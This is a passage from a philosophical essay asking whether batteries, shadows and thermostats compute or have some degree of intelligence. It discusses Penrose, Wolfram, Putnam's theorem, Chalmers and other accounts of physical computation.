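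The premise still holds because it requires only that a process be computable to any desired precision. Calculating the shadow's length to the nearest millimetre takes only a limited number of digits of the height and the angle. A weather forecast takes many more digits because small errors grow quickly, but a finite number is still enough for a forecast of any given length. Weather can therefore be unpredictable in practice and still be computable.

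In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards studied the standard equation for waves in three dimensions, such as sound waves. They described a starting wave that a Turing machine can compute to any desired precision. The equation determines exactly how the wave develops, yet no Turing machine can approximate its shape at a certain later time to every desired precision. The starting wave has extremely low but steep ripples. When waves converge on a point from all sides, the height there depends on both the height and the steepness of the starting wave, and a procedure for computing the heights does not always provide one for computing the steepness.

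Nobody knows whether such a starting wave is physically possible. Air could not carry it, because air is made of molecules and cannot have ripples finer than the spaces between them. A computer could calculate the later wave if it had the starting wave's steepness as well as its heights.

Chance poses a more ordinary problem for the premise. Quantum mechanics gives only the odds that a radioactive atom will decay in the next minute. If a Geiger counter ran forever and its clicks were truly random, no Turing machine could print the same sequence. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands provisionally take radioactive decay as evidence that some physical events are not computable. This randomness does not make radioactive material any more intelligent, and a gradualist can weaken the premise to require only that the odds be computable, which is enough for most purposes.

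István Németi and his collaborators have described how a traveller who entered a slowly rotating black hole might learn whether a program ever stops. A computer on Earth would run the program and send a signal if it stopped. In theory, the computer's endless future could pass before a definite moment on the traveller's watch, so if no signal had arrived by then, the traveller would know that the program runs forever. The proposal is highly controversial, but it shows that the physical thesis could be false even if the original thesis about clerks is true.

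### Penrose's argument from Gödel

None of these examples is about the brain, but the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued in books published in 1989 and 1994 that human understanding is uncomputable.

Penrose argued that the brain must use some uncomputable physical process. Suppose a Turing machine could produce exactly the truths of arithmetic that a mathematician can recognise. Its output would match the theorems of some formal system F, which is a set of axioms with mechanical rules of proof. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a statement about numbers that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F proved it, F would have proved something false. So if F proves only truths, it cannot prove the statement, and the statement is true. Penrose thought the mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that the statement is true, which F cannot prove. He concluded that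 the mathematician cannot be equivalent to F or any other machine, and he looked for the uncomputable process in the unfinished theory that would unite quantum mechanics with gravity.

The standard reply is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then the statement is true. F can prove this too. To do better than F, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and it is hard to see how anyone could check this for a system complicated enough to match a human brain. Excellent mathematicians have been wrong about far simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years developing axioms for arithmetic and believed they were consistent until Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in a 1902 letter. Penrose answered that he was concerned with what mathematicians regard as beyond doubt after careful thought, not with their slips.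 But Frege had thought carefully, and most logicians find the standard reply convincing.

Penrose's argument also concerns an unusual ability, knowing whether a formal system is consistent. A toddler can recognise a rose without this ability, so the argument gives no direct reason to think that recognising a rose is uncomputable.

### Working out what is relevant

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that every living thing, from bacteria to the toddler, has to pick out the few features that matter from the unlimited number in its surroundings. In the garden, the features might include the angle of each petal, the ants on the stem and the sound of a passing lorry. Which are relevant depends on whether the person wants to smell the rose, pick it or avoid sneezing.

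Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can fully account for organisms' ability to pick out what matters. An algorithm operates in what they call a "small world", where someone has already specified the possible inputs and moves, whereas organisms live in a "large world" without such a specification. An algorithm that searched for relevant features would need a list of candidates, but no complete list exists, and relevant features have no common property that would identify them. Deciding what to put on the list is also a problem of relevance, so it would require another search, and so on forever. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that organisms must pick out what matters some other way.

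Jaeger and colleagues see a sharp break between living and lifeless things because organisms build and maintain themselves. They argue that because a bacterium can die, some things are good or bad for it, and it has goals of its own. Candle flames and hurricanes keep themselves going for a while but do not make their own parts. Jaeger and colleagues associate the opposite view with people who think that every physical process is computable and that minds arise as computation gradually becomes more complex.

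The endless series of searches may not be necessary. A bacterium can detect certain chemicals without starting from a list of everything that might matter. It has receptors for them because ancestors with useful receptors survived, and Jaeger and colleagues themselves accept that evolution can build in such reactions. A program could start with similar built-in reactions and revise them by trial and error.

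Their argument also may not count against the computability premise. They say their account requires no new forces or laws of physics. If the existing laws are computable, a detailed enough simulation of a bacterium and its surroundings would show the bacterium swimming towards sugar as often as a real one does. Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can imitate the process, but deny that they can capture it completely. This could be a good reason to deny that the bacterium is computing, but the premise requires only that the simulation be accurate.

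Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands ask whether Turing machines set a limit on every kind of mechanistic intelligence, including neural networks and quantum computers, and whether human minds are mechanistic. They rely on the same distinction. They think intelligent behaviour is computable because someone could in principle model it, even though the brain is not literally a computer. One of their examples is Bittorio, a simulated ring of cells from the work of Francisco Varela and his colleagues. Bittorio changes its pattern in response to only some outside disturbances, so in a minimal sense it picks out what is relevant to it, yet a simple rule fully describes its behaviour.

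They are less sure about experience and agency, which Bittorio seems to lack. They think cognitive scientists have tacitly treated the limits of Turing machines as the limits of the mind, and should examine the alternatives more rigorously. That seems fair. The premise is plausible, and nobody has a convincing counterexample from the brain, but nobody has proved it.

### Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence

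Even if every physical process is computable and itself computes, a strong gradualist still has to show that computing amounts to intelligence. Wolfram has done more than anyone to connect computation with intelligence.

He started from cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Each cell is either black (1) or white (0), and its colour depends on three cells in the row above: the one directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbours. Under the rule that Wolfram calls rule 30, a cell is black in two cases. Either the upper-left cell is black and the other two are white, or the upper-left cell is white and at least one of the other two is black. Starting from a single black cell, the first five rows are:

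```
        1
       111
      11001
     1101111
    110010001
```

The middle cell of the third row is white, for example, because all three cells above it are black. The pattern has some regular parts, but much of it looks random however many rows one draws. By 2010 Wolfram's company had used the rule to generate random numbers for 23 years.

Other rules are much more predictable. If a cell turns black whenever any of the three cells above it is black, the rows are 1, 111, 11111 and so on. Anyone can work out that the thousandth row will have 1,999 black cells without drawing all the rows.

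Some very simple rules are universal. With the right starting row, rule 110 can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, and Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), counts at least three others like it among the 256 simplest rules. His Principle of Computational Equivalence generalises from such cases. It states that there is "essentially just one highest level of computational sophistication", and that almost every process that is not obviously simple reaches it, even if it starts from something as plain as a single black cell. Brains cannot exceed this level either, because anything a brain computes, it computes by a physical process.

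Wolfram's principle is difficult to test. He describes it as partly a law of nature, partly an abstract fact and partly a definition, and no experiment can refute a definition. The critical essay *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence* notes that he never states it in a formula, but also that the Church–Turing thesis has none. The phrase "obviously simple", which determines which processes the principle covers, is also vague.

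Wolfram writes that if intelligence is a matter of sophisticated computation, we should see it "all over the place". In a 2010 talk, *Computation and the Future of the Human Condition*, he said that the expression "the weather has a mind of its own" is not so silly, because moving air and water are as computationally sophisticated as a brain. In "Physics as intelligence", a note in his book, he extends this to the smallest scales, where the laws of physics should show the sophistication that people usually associate with intelligence. He adds that this gives some support to the religious idea of an intelligence that permeates the universe.

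These remarks sound like strong gradualism, but Wolfram qualifies them. In the same talk he called sophisticated computation only a necessary condition for intelligence. Having four legs is likewise necessary for being a normal horse, but tables have four legs too. He doubts that anyone can define intelligence in the abstract, and thinks that in practice the word refers to things that resemble humans or share their history. In *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (2018), he also said that people would probably not call something intelligent if it could only add two numbers.

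### A threshold instead of a gradient

Under Wolfram's principle, everything above a low threshold is equally sophisticated, including a thunderstorm, a brain and rule 110. The principle therefore doesn't provide the ranking that strong gradualism needs, in which a person is well above a thermostat and a thermostat is above a battery, with nothing at zero.

The battery may well fall below the threshold. If its bulb lost a tenth of its brightness every hour, after ten hours it would have 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35 per cent, of its original brightness, and anyone could calculate this without working through the hours in between. Real batteries fade less evenly, but a smooth curve still describes them. Wolfram calls behaviour that allows such shortcuts computationally reducible. The shadow's behaviour allows them too, and the thermostat repeats its cycle of heating and cooling. Repetition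 is one of Wolfram's examples of obviously simple behaviour.

The battery's computation is either trivial or as sophisticated as a person's, depending on how closely one looks. Neither answer implies that the battery has a little intelligence, as a gradualist might claim. Inside the battery, vast numbers of charged particles collide. Their motion is not obviously simple, so by Wolfram's principle it should be as sophisticated as the activity of a brain, but the same is true of the particles in a cup of tea.

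Computer scientists recognise levels of computing power below universality. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. By switching between two states, it can tell whether a row of ones contains an even number of them. It cannot check whether brackets match in expressions of unlimited length, because it would have to count without limit. A machine that also has an unlimited stack, a memory in which only the last item stored is available, can check the brackets but cannot do everything a Turing machine can.

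The thermostat looks like a finite automaton with two states, since its heater is either on or off. The shadow seems to need only one state, because its earlier positions don't affect its later ones. Each level in the hierarchy of machines has abilities that the level below completely lacks, so the levels don't form a gradient, and a machine with only one state has no memory. The hierarchy is also an idealisation, because every real computer has limited storage and is, strictly speaking, a finite automaton with an enormous number of states.

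### Equal power and unequal skill

A universal system can carry out any computation if it starts in the right state and has enough time and memory. We can infer very little about what a system actually does from the fact that it is universal. Two identical laptops are equally powerful, but if only one has a chess program, only that one can play chess. A row of cells following rule 110 could play chess too if someone worked out the right starting row, but that step would require nearly all the cleverness. Similarly, a storm cannot recognise a rose, even if it is as computationally sophisticated as a brain.

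Speed matters too. A thief who tries the combinations of a six-digit lock one by one will need about half a million attempts on average, while a locksmith who can feel when a digit is right might need five. Both will eventually open the lock, so a theory based only on computability cannot distinguish them. On Chis-Ciure and Levin's measure of search efficiency, the locksmith scores 5 for needing a hundred thousand times fewer attempts, and the thief scores 0 if we count trying every combination as blind search.

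This difference is central to Brock's account. Like Wolfram, he thinks that any physical process can be a computation, and that digital, mechanical and neural computation probably have equal power in principle. But he thinks power in principle is the wrong thing to ask about when judging intelligence, because some problems are easy for one kind of computation and practically impossible for another. For instance, steering one shape around others is extremely hard in its general form, yet animals constantly solve versions of this problem as they move. He therefore counts only some computations as intelligent.

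Brock speculates about what sets these computations apart. He suggests that an intelligent system combines several kinds of computation, as an animal does with its nerves and muscles, and that its parts can interact in many ways, including ways nobody planned. He mentions an experiment in which surgeons grafted an eye onto a tadpole's tail. The eye grew a connection to the nervous system, and the tadpole began to respond to light that reached the eye. A thermostat has nothing comparable. If someone puts a candle under the strip, no other part can detect and correct the problem, whereas a person who is unsure about a rose in poor light can bend down and smell it.

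Brock admits that researchers might never agree on a fixed set of properties and might have to settle for calling intelligence a complex form of computation. Even that loose description could exclude the battery and the shadow.

Wolfram has moved in a similar direction, at least when writing about brains. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), he says that brains turn large amounts of sensory information into a small number of decisions, mostly by finding regularities that let them skip the details. He says they do not perform "computation in general". People can hold only five to seven items in working memory, which is one reason they cannot run ordinary computer programs in their heads. On this account, a brain is useful because it performs a particular kind of computation, and a storm's sophistication is no reason to think that the storm performs that kind too.

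### Whether gradualism needs the premise

Gradualism could be true even if some physical processes are not computable. If Penrose is right that mathematicians' understanding is not computable, some mathematicians are still better at mathematics than others. Jaeger and colleagues believe that minds are not computable, but also that living things differ by degree. In their view, every organism can work out what is relevant, and animals with nervous systems evolved to do so in more complex situations. Even strong gradualism could be true if every physical process contained a little of whatever uncomputable ingredient made people intelligent.

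Being uncomputable would not make a physical process intelligent. In 1982 Jon Doyle suggested that molecules settling into equilibrium, which he said happens "easily, reproducibly, and mindlessly", might perform operations that no Turing machine can. If he is right, a process can do something computers cannot without any intelligence.

A completely computable universe could contain things with no intelligence. One example is a universe that starts as a row of white cells, where a cell in a later row is black only if one of the cells above it is black. Every later row will then be white too. A Turing machine could compute the whole history of this universe, but nothing ever happens in it, and only someone already committed to strong gradualism would say that it contains a little intelligence.

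If the computability premise is true, it helps gradualists by ruling out the claim that people differ from batteries because brains do something no computer could reproduce. But computable processes can still differ in kind. A program that sorts names alphabetically and one that prints the same letter forever are both computable, but the second does not sort names to any degree.

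## Whether a battery or a shadow computes anything

A weather service can simulate a thunderstorm by dividing the air into boxes and repeatedly calculating how each box affects its neighbours. The service's computer runs a program, but that does not mean the storm does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* makes the same point about rocks, rivers and planetary systems, whose behaviour a computer may well be able to model even if they compute nothing.

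The philosopher Jack Copeland coined the name "Church–Turing fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that if the brain is a mechanism, the Church–Turing thesis shows that it computes, or at least that a Turing machine could simulate it. This mistake obscures the difference between being computable and computing. The thesis is only about computation by human clerks, and as the blog post *The Church-Turing Fallacy* points out, it leaves open which physical systems compute.

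In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (2007), Piccinini suggests that the mathematician John von Neumann may have been the first to make the mistake. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown that a network of simplified nerve cells with a tape can do whatever a Turing machine can. It follows that if the brain's activity is a computation, such a network could carry it out. But this conclusion depends on the assumption that the brain computes, so it can't be used to prove that assumption.

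According to Copeland's *The Broad Conception of Computation*, a machine that computes must have a part whose configurations can stand for the inputs, and activity inside the machine must produce configurations that stand for the outputs. The machine also needs some basic operations and a way of performing them in a set order, often feeding the result of one into the next. A pocket calculator has all of this. The battery's chemical reaction slowly runs down, and it is hard to say which parts of the reaction would be the basic operations or what the inputs would stand for.

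Several philosophers have nevertheless argued that the battery does compute, and some have argued that it runs practically every program there is.

### Putnam's theorem

The philosopher Ian Hinckfuss suggested that a pail of water contains so many microscopic processes that it might, by chance, briefly run the program of a human mind. William Lycan discussed the idea in print in 1981. In 1988 Hilary Putnam published what he presented as a proof of a much stronger claim, that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton. His proof deals first with automata that have no inputs and go from one state to the next according to a rule.

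Suppose a bulb drains a battery from 1.5 volts to 0.9 volts in six hours, at a steady tenth of a volt per hour. Now take a machine with two states, A and B, whose only rule is that A leads to B and B leads to A. To show that the battery runs this machine, Putnam would divide the discharge into six intervals and label them:

| Hour | Voltage | State of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1.4 | A |
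| 2 | 1.4 to 1.3 | B |
| 3 | 1.3 to 1.2 | A |
| 4 | 1.2 to 1.1 | B |
| 5 | 1.1 to 1.0 | A |
| 6 | 1.0 to 0.9 | B |

State A now means the voltage is in the first, third or fifth interval, and state B means it is in one of the others. As the battery runs down, it goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, as the rule requires.

With different labels, the same discharge runs a different program. It runs a countdown if the first three intervals stand for 3, 2 and 1, and the last three all stand for 0. Six positions of the shadow on the lawn would work equally well. The method works for any object that never returns to exactly the same total state. Putnam thought that ordinary objects meet this condition because light and gravity from their changing surroundings always affect them.

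In the 1960s Putnam had proposed that mental states are like the states of a Turing machine, and he later used the theorem against that view. If having a mind is only a matter of running the right program, and a rock runs every program, then a rock has a mind. He took this as a reason to reject the theory rather than to accept that rocks and batteries have minds.

John Searle reached a similar conclusion with a less formal argument. As Shagrir notes in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Searle claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word-processing program. He reasoned that a wall has so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the program's steps. He concluded that a system computes only relative to an observer who interprets it that way. This applies to laptops as well as walls, so on his view a scientist could not discover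 that the brain is a computer the way one might discover that the heart is a pump.

*A Cognitive Computation Fallacy?* (Bishop, 2009) supports Searle's view with the example of a two-input electronic gate. The gate outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", this is an AND gate. If 0 volts means "true", the same gate outputs "true" whenever at least one input is true, which makes it an OR gate, and nothing in the gate itself determines which reading is correct.

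The example also shows that the gate's physics limits how an observer can interpret it. An XOR gate gives "true" for two of the four pairs of inputs, while Bishop's gate puts out 5 volts for only one. Renaming the voltages can't make Bishop's gate an XOR gate, so its physics rules out some computations even though it does not determine a single one.

### Inputs the battery never received

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argued that Putnam had matched only a record of one run of the machine. To run a program, an object in state A has to go reliably into state B, however it came to be in A. The battery doesn't do this, because it stays in A if someone unscrews the bulb during the third hour.

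Chalmers then showed how to repair the proof. Suppose an object contains a clock and a dial. The clock is a part that goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and the dial is a part that stays wherever someone sets it. Putnam's labels can then be applied to the states of the clock, and other settings of the dial supply physical states for any steps of the program that the actual run left out. Chalmers admits that such an object really does run every automaton that takes no inputs. A battery sealed with its bulb could serve as a clock for a few hours, and a movable pointer on the case could be the dial.

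He thinks this does no harm, because an automaton without inputs is trivial. From any starting state it can only follow one fixed path, which eventually loops. He says a wind-up toy or a videotape of his life could also go through a fixed series of states, and neither would be thinking. A program that matters for the mind has to branch, and an object runs it only if it would also have responded correctly to inputs it did not receive.

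The thermostat meets this condition. Suppose it switches the heater on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C, and leaves it unchanged in between. This rule has two states and three kinds of input, and it holds for all six combinations, even on a mild day when the room never gets cold.

The battery can meet the condition too, but only for a very small program. Suppose someone decides every hour whether to leave the bulb on. An hour with the bulb on moves the battery into the next interval, and an hour with it off leaves the voltage roughly unchanged. With the labels in the table, the battery is in state A after an even number of lit hours and in state B after an odd number. This would hold for any pattern of lit and unlit hours with at most five lit, so the battery can compute whether the number of lit hours is odd or even, up to five. Chalmers's condition rules out the claim that the battery computes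 everything, but it still allows simple computations like this one.

The shadow is a weaker candidate than the battery, because its earlier positions have no effect on its later ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a rock that the morning sun warms one degree at a time. Someone could label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1, but one temperature does not cause the next, since the sun causes them all. The shadow's positions do not cause one another either. If anything computes where the shadow will fall, it is the sun, the Earth and the post together.

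For larger programs, Chalmers also requires separate parts of the object to match separate parts of the program and to affect one another as the program's parts do. In a circuit that adds long numbers, for example, each digit has its own wires. Without this condition, some very simple devices would count as running complicated programs. Suppose a program checks whether a number is prime and then prints 0 whatever it finds. A box that prints 0 without checking anything has the same inputs and outputs. If the box also had a dial and kept a list of all its inputs, someone could label its states so that it counted as testing for primes. The battery's single voltage has no separate parts, so it can't meet the condition.

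A newer proposal excludes even the battery's odd-and-even program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Neal Anderson and Piccinini argued in 2024 that the exact physical state must not reveal more about the rest of the computation than the label does. A reading of 1.05 volts shows that the battery is in its fifth interval and has only one left, whereas the label A could also mean the first. In a memory chip, by contrast, the exact voltage of a cell storing a 1 normally reveals nothing about how often that cell has changed.

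### Bishop's argument about experience

Bishop argues that computational theories of consciousness imply that a rock is conscious, even though it lacks a robot's inputs. He imagines a robot that sees a red square and whose experience depends only on the program it runs. If an experimenter fixes all the robot's inputs in advance for a few minutes, the program can no longer branch, so its states form a single series. Anyone can then match that series to the states of a rock, as Putnam did. The rock should therefore have the robot's experience, and conscious "pixies" would be everywhere. Bishop finds this panpsychist conclusion implausible, so he rejects computational theories of consciousness.

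His illustration fits the battery. He borrows from Turing a wheel with three positions, which moves on by one position at each tick of a clock unless a brake is on. If the brake is on for two ticks and then off for three, the wheel goes through positions 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 1. To make the battery run this sequence, we only have to let its first, second, third and sixth intervals stand for position 1, its fourth for position 2 and its fifth for position 3.

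Chalmers would reply that the battery could not have responded if someone had used the brake differently. Bishop already answered this objection in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) and develops the answer in his later paper. An engineer could remove from the robot, one by one, all the responses that the fixed inputs will never trigger. The robot would then go through its states like clockwork. It seems odd that its experience could fade because it had lost parts of its program it was never going to use.

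Ron Chrisley objected that the removals make a physical difference, because the original robot checks its input at every step and the stripped-down one does not. Chalmers answers that a system's experience depends on its whole organisation, including the responses it doesn't use.

Whoever is right about experience, the argument does not apply to intelligence. A recording of a chess game contains all the right moves, but it cannot play chess, because it would make the same moves whatever its opponent did. The ability to recognise roses depends partly on what one would do if shown a tulip. If an engineer removed a robot's responses to other flowers, the robot would lose its ability to recognise roses, even if it saw only roses that day.

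### Labels that do all the work

Copeland also objected that Putnam starts with a program, watches what an object does and only then chooses labels that make the two match. In a genuine case of computation, Copeland argued, the labels come first and stay fixed. Horsman and colleagues make a related criticism of some claims about unusual computers. A researcher starts a process in a soap bubble or a stone, compares the object's first and last states, and then picks a computation that would connect them. The researcher needs the answer to choose the labels, so the process can't be used to find it.

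The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the claim that a waterfall plays chess. With suitable labels, the arrangement of its droplets could represent a chess position, and their later arrangement could represent a good reply. Aaronson proposed comparing a chess program that can use the waterfall with one that cannot. The first program has to translate the board into droplets and the droplets back into a move. If that takes as much work as finding the move directly, the translation is computing the move and the waterfall contributes nothing.

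Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, put these ideas into a general definition. Let *g* be one step of an abstract machine, and let *f* be what a physical system does in the same time. Each abstract state *y* has its own group of physical states, and the groups don't overlap. The system carries out the computation if, for every *y*,

decode(*f*(encode(*y*))) = *g*(*y*).

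For the battery and its bulb, we can encode A as 1.45 volts, wait an hour, measure 1.35 volts and decode this as B, the state that follows A under the machine's rule. The definition also requires every physical state in a group to lead to the same next group. Otherwise the result would depend on which state in the group we chose.

Wolpert and Korbel accept that one system can often carry out infinitely many computations, depending on the code. A laptop's designers choose its code in advance. For brains, cells, ant colonies and turbulent water, scientists have to infer or impose a code, and more than one may fit. Wolpert and Korbel therefore look for the set of all computations a system carries out rather than a single true one.

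They note that researchers usually add an unstated rule that the encoding and decoding must not hide a significant computation. Without it, the encoded input could already contain the answer, and the system would not have to change at all. They suggest enforcing the rule by limiting how long encoding and decoding may take. For instance, the number of steps might grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. If that power is two, an input of 100 symbols allows about 10,000 steps. Trying every string of 100 zeros and ones would take about 10³⁰ steps, so the encoding and decoding could not include such a search.

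This rule should exclude the waterfall that plays chess, but it does not exclude the battery that tells odd from even. Reading a voltmeter and checking a six-row table takes little work, and the battery's own voltage reflects how many hours the bulb has been on.

### Having computation as a function

Piccinini excludes the battery for a different reason. On his account, something computes only if computing is its function, just as pumping blood is the function of a heart. Its parts must work together to transform states according to a rule, and the rule must depend only on differences between those states, not on what they are made of. This is why people can add with beads, gears or voltages.

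A fence post's shadow has no function, although a gardener might find it useful. A battery's function is to supply current. A pattern of beads could not do that, however closely it matched the battery's pattern of voltages, because a bulb needs energy. The thermostat is a less clear case. Its strip could signal the heater by wire, lever or radio, so the signal looks like something the thermostat could compute with. But a signal that can only be on or off leaves very little to compute.

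Piccinini's account has the advantage of explaining how a computer can make an error. If a faulty calculator gives 5 for 2 + 2, Piccinini can say that it has failed to add. On an account based only on causes and effects, the calculator has correctly computed some other function for which 5 is the right answer.

The weak point is the idea of a function. Campbell and Yang (2019), in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, doubt that anyone can explain in purely physical terms what gives a thing its function. It is easy to say that a calculator gets its function from its designers, but that answer doesn't work for brains. Natural selection is the obvious candidate for brains, though philosophers disagree about whether it is enough.

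### Using a system to compute

Horsman and colleagues look at what people do with a computer. They picture a computation as a path between two levels, with numbers and other abstract things above and physical things below. Their example is the addition of two binary numbers, 01 and 10, which are one and two:

```
abstract    01, 10  ------- addition ------->  11
              |                                ^
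            encode                           decode
              |                                |
              v                                |
physical   voltages  ---- circuit runs --->  voltages
```

The user starts at the top left with two numbers and wants their sum, at the top right. One route is to add them by hand. The other goes down, along and up. The user goes down by encoding the numbers as voltages, high for 1 and low for 0. Running the circuit changes the voltages, which is the step along. The user then goes up by decoding the new voltages as binary 11, or three. If both routes always give the same answer, the user can rely on the circuit and skip the arithmetic.

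Before anyone can trust the circuit, an engineer has to test it by working out the answer separately and comparing it with the circuit's output. Horsman and colleagues call this an experiment. Computing begins when people know the device well enough to use it for answers they do not already have. If nobody and nothing encodes its inputs or decodes its outputs, the circuit is only a physical object with changing voltages.

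They deny that this makes computing a matter of opinion, as it was for Searle, because an observer can check whether a student is using a calculator. The user does not have to be human or conscious, since another computer could do the encoding and decoding, but it must be able to use the code in question. A cat that walks over a keyboard and happens to type a program for solving an equation is not solving the equation.

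They also reject the saying that everything simulates itself. To simulate a bridge, an engineer has to describe it, put the description into a computer and translate the result back. A bridge standing in the wind involves none of these steps, so it isn't simulating itself.

### The shadow on a sundial

Comparing a shadow on a plain wall with the same shadow on a sundial is a good test of this account. Suppose a metal rod, parallel to the Earth's axis, sticks out of a south-facing wall. Its shadow moves across the bricks all day and nobody pays any attention. Then a mason carves hour lines into the wall, and people begin to tell the time by the shadow, although the rod, the sunlight and the shadow have not changed.

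The hour lines add a code that is fixed before anyone takes a reading, and working them out takes some trigonometry. On this wall, the tangent of the angle between the noon line and a later hour line equals the cosine of the latitude times the tangent of the hour angle, which is 15 degrees multiplied by the number of hours after noon. The lines for one, two and three o'clock therefore lie about 9, 20 and 32 degrees from the noon line. The mason does the calculation once, and afterwards a passer-by can tell the time just by looking. The mason therefore supplies some of the intelligence behind the sundial, but this doesn't make the shadow intelligent.

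Even with its lines, the sundial may be closer to a measuring instrument than to a computer in the sense of Horsman and colleagues. The passer-by decodes the shadow but does not encode anything, because the sun sets the starting conditions. An architect who wants to know whether a new building will shade a playground can encode the question by shining a lamp on a scale model at the angle the sun will have on a certain date, then decode the answer by looking where the shadow falls. This shadow helps to compute something, although it is still only a patch with less light than its surroundings and would fall in the same place if nobody were there to read it.

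The idea that computing requires a user does not support strong gradualism. It implies that an unused shadow does not compute. If the shadow an architect uses does compute, it does so because of what the architect does, and it would be strange to say that a shadow becomes slightly intelligent when someone uses it.

### Whether the solar system computes the laws of motion

Campbell and Yang defend the opposite view, that nearly everything computes. In their main example, the input is the position, speed and mass of every body in the solar system at one time, and the output is the arrangement of those bodies at a later time. If the planets had started in different places, they would still have moved according to the laws of motion. So the solar system would also have responded correctly to other inputs, and by Chalmers's standard it computes those laws.

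Copeland had tried to block this conclusion by requiring an algorithm and an architecture, meaning a set of parts that can carry out the algorithm's operations. Ordinary computer programs shift and combine digits in small stores called registers. Copeland thought it ludicrous to suppose the solar system contains registers, and challenged his opponents to say what it has instead.

Campbell and Yang answer with a cellular automaton. They draw rulers across the Earth's orbit and divide each ruler into positive and negative stretches. Each ruler has a cell, which contains 1 if the Earth is in a positive stretch and 0 if it is in a negative one, so six rulers might give the row 110000. If the Earth's next position corresponds to 011000, they write rules that change the first row into the second. Each rule can depend on every cell in the row. More rulers would give the position more precisely,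 and others could cover speeds, masses and the remaining planets. The resulting automaton has an architecture and an algorithm, and astronomers can choose the labels in advance because they can predict where the planets will go.

This seems to meet Copeland's challenge as he stated it, but the algorithm is hardly more than a list of answers. With six cells there are 64 possible rows, and a complete set of rules needs an entry for each cell in each row, or 384 entries. With 100 cells it would need more than 10³² entries. Nobody could write the list without first using the laws of motion to work out what follows what.

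The labels also cause a technical problem. Two possible positions of the Earth can lie in the same stretch of every ruler, and so give the same row, even though only one is about to cross into the next stretch. No rule based only on the row can be right about both. Finer rulers make such cases rarer but don't remove them, so the match is probably only approximate by Wolpert and Korbel's definition.

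Campbell and Yang do not mind if their conclusion sounds odd. They say they want a notion of computing that a theory of the mind can use, not the everyday one, which obviously excludes planets. For them, describing what a system computes is a way of describing how its states cause one another. The battery also computes in this sense, but that only means its earlier states help to cause its later ones, which everyone already knew.

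### Computing everything and computing something

Putnam's theorem leads to unlimited pancomputationalism, the view that every physical system, or at least every sufficiently complex one, performs every computation. Campbell and Yang defend limited pancomputationalism, the view that every deterministic physical system performs at least one computation. Chalmers also accepts a limited version, although he rejects Putnam's conclusion.

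The unlimited version would undermine strong gradualism. If the battery runs every program, it runs whatever program the person's brain runs while recognising the rose, as well as the program of a chess champion. If intelligence consists in running programs, the battery, the shadow and the person are all equally intelligent, so strong gradualists can't rank them as their view requires.

Under the limited version, systems can still be ranked by the computations they perform. When critics complain that this version makes computation trivial, its defenders answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that a rock and a laptop compute in the same sense and differ because they perform different computations. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that computing alone does not explain why a laptop can sort photographs and a rock cannot, let alone show that either is intelligent.

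Some physicists have gone further and proposed that the universe is a computer. The German engineer Konrad Zuse suggested in 1969 that it is a giant cellular automaton. Copeland and colleagues think a universe could have been like that but that ours is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is little positive evidence for the idea. Even if Zuse was right, and people and shadows are all patterns in the same automaton, we could not tell from his theory which patterns are intelligent.

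It is also not obvious how to rank computations in an order that matches anyone's idea of intelligence. Counting states would wrongly rank the battery well above the thermostat, because the battery goes through about sixty states as it runs down, measured to the nearest hundredth of a volt, while the thermostat has two. Wolpert and Korbel suggest estimating how much computation a system does from how hard it is to compress a record of its behaviour. But a completely random record is the hardest to compress, so anyone using this measure has to separate computation from noise. Even then, a system could do a great deal of computing to no purpose.

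Wolpert and Korbel also discuss the value of a computation, which is closer to what people usually mean by intelligence. They imagine an agent that uses information about its surroundings to work out what to do and then acts. The computation is valuable to the extent that it improves the agent's prospects, for example by helping it find energy. A bacterium that swims towards sugar could score well on this measure. The battery's odd-and-even program would score zero, because tracking the lit hours doesn't help the battery last longer.

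## Whether a thermostat has goals and beliefs

Unlike the battery's odd-and-even program, a thermostat's one simple computation is useful because the result switches a heater on or off. Engineers and philosophers often treat the thermostat as the simplest machine with a goal, and a few have said it also has beliefs.

Suppose someone sets the thermostat to 20 °C when it is 5 °C outside and, as before, it switches the heater on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C. The room loses heat in proportion to the temperature difference between inside and outside, so at 20 °C it cools by about 1.5 °C an hour. The heater can add 4.5 °C an hour, so with it on, the room gains about 3 °C an hour and warms from 19.5 to 20.5 °C in 20 minutes. With it off, the room takes 40 minutes to cool down again, so the heater runs for a third of the time.

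Someone then opens a window slightly, which doubles the heat loss. The heater now runs for 40 minutes of every hour instead of 20, and the room stays between the same two temperatures. With a timer that ran the heater for 20 minutes an hour, the room would have cooled to about 12.5 °C. If the window is open wide enough to quadruple the original heat loss, the thermostat keeps the heater on all the time, but the room still settles at about 16 °C. Once someone shuts the window, the room warms to 20.5 °C and the usual cycle resumes.

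### Settling and correcting an error

A marble pushed up the side of a bowl also returns to the bottom, rocking back and forth until friction stops it. A heated stone left in a cooler room cools towards room temperature. If having a goal only means tending towards an end state despite disturbances, the marble and the stone have goals too.

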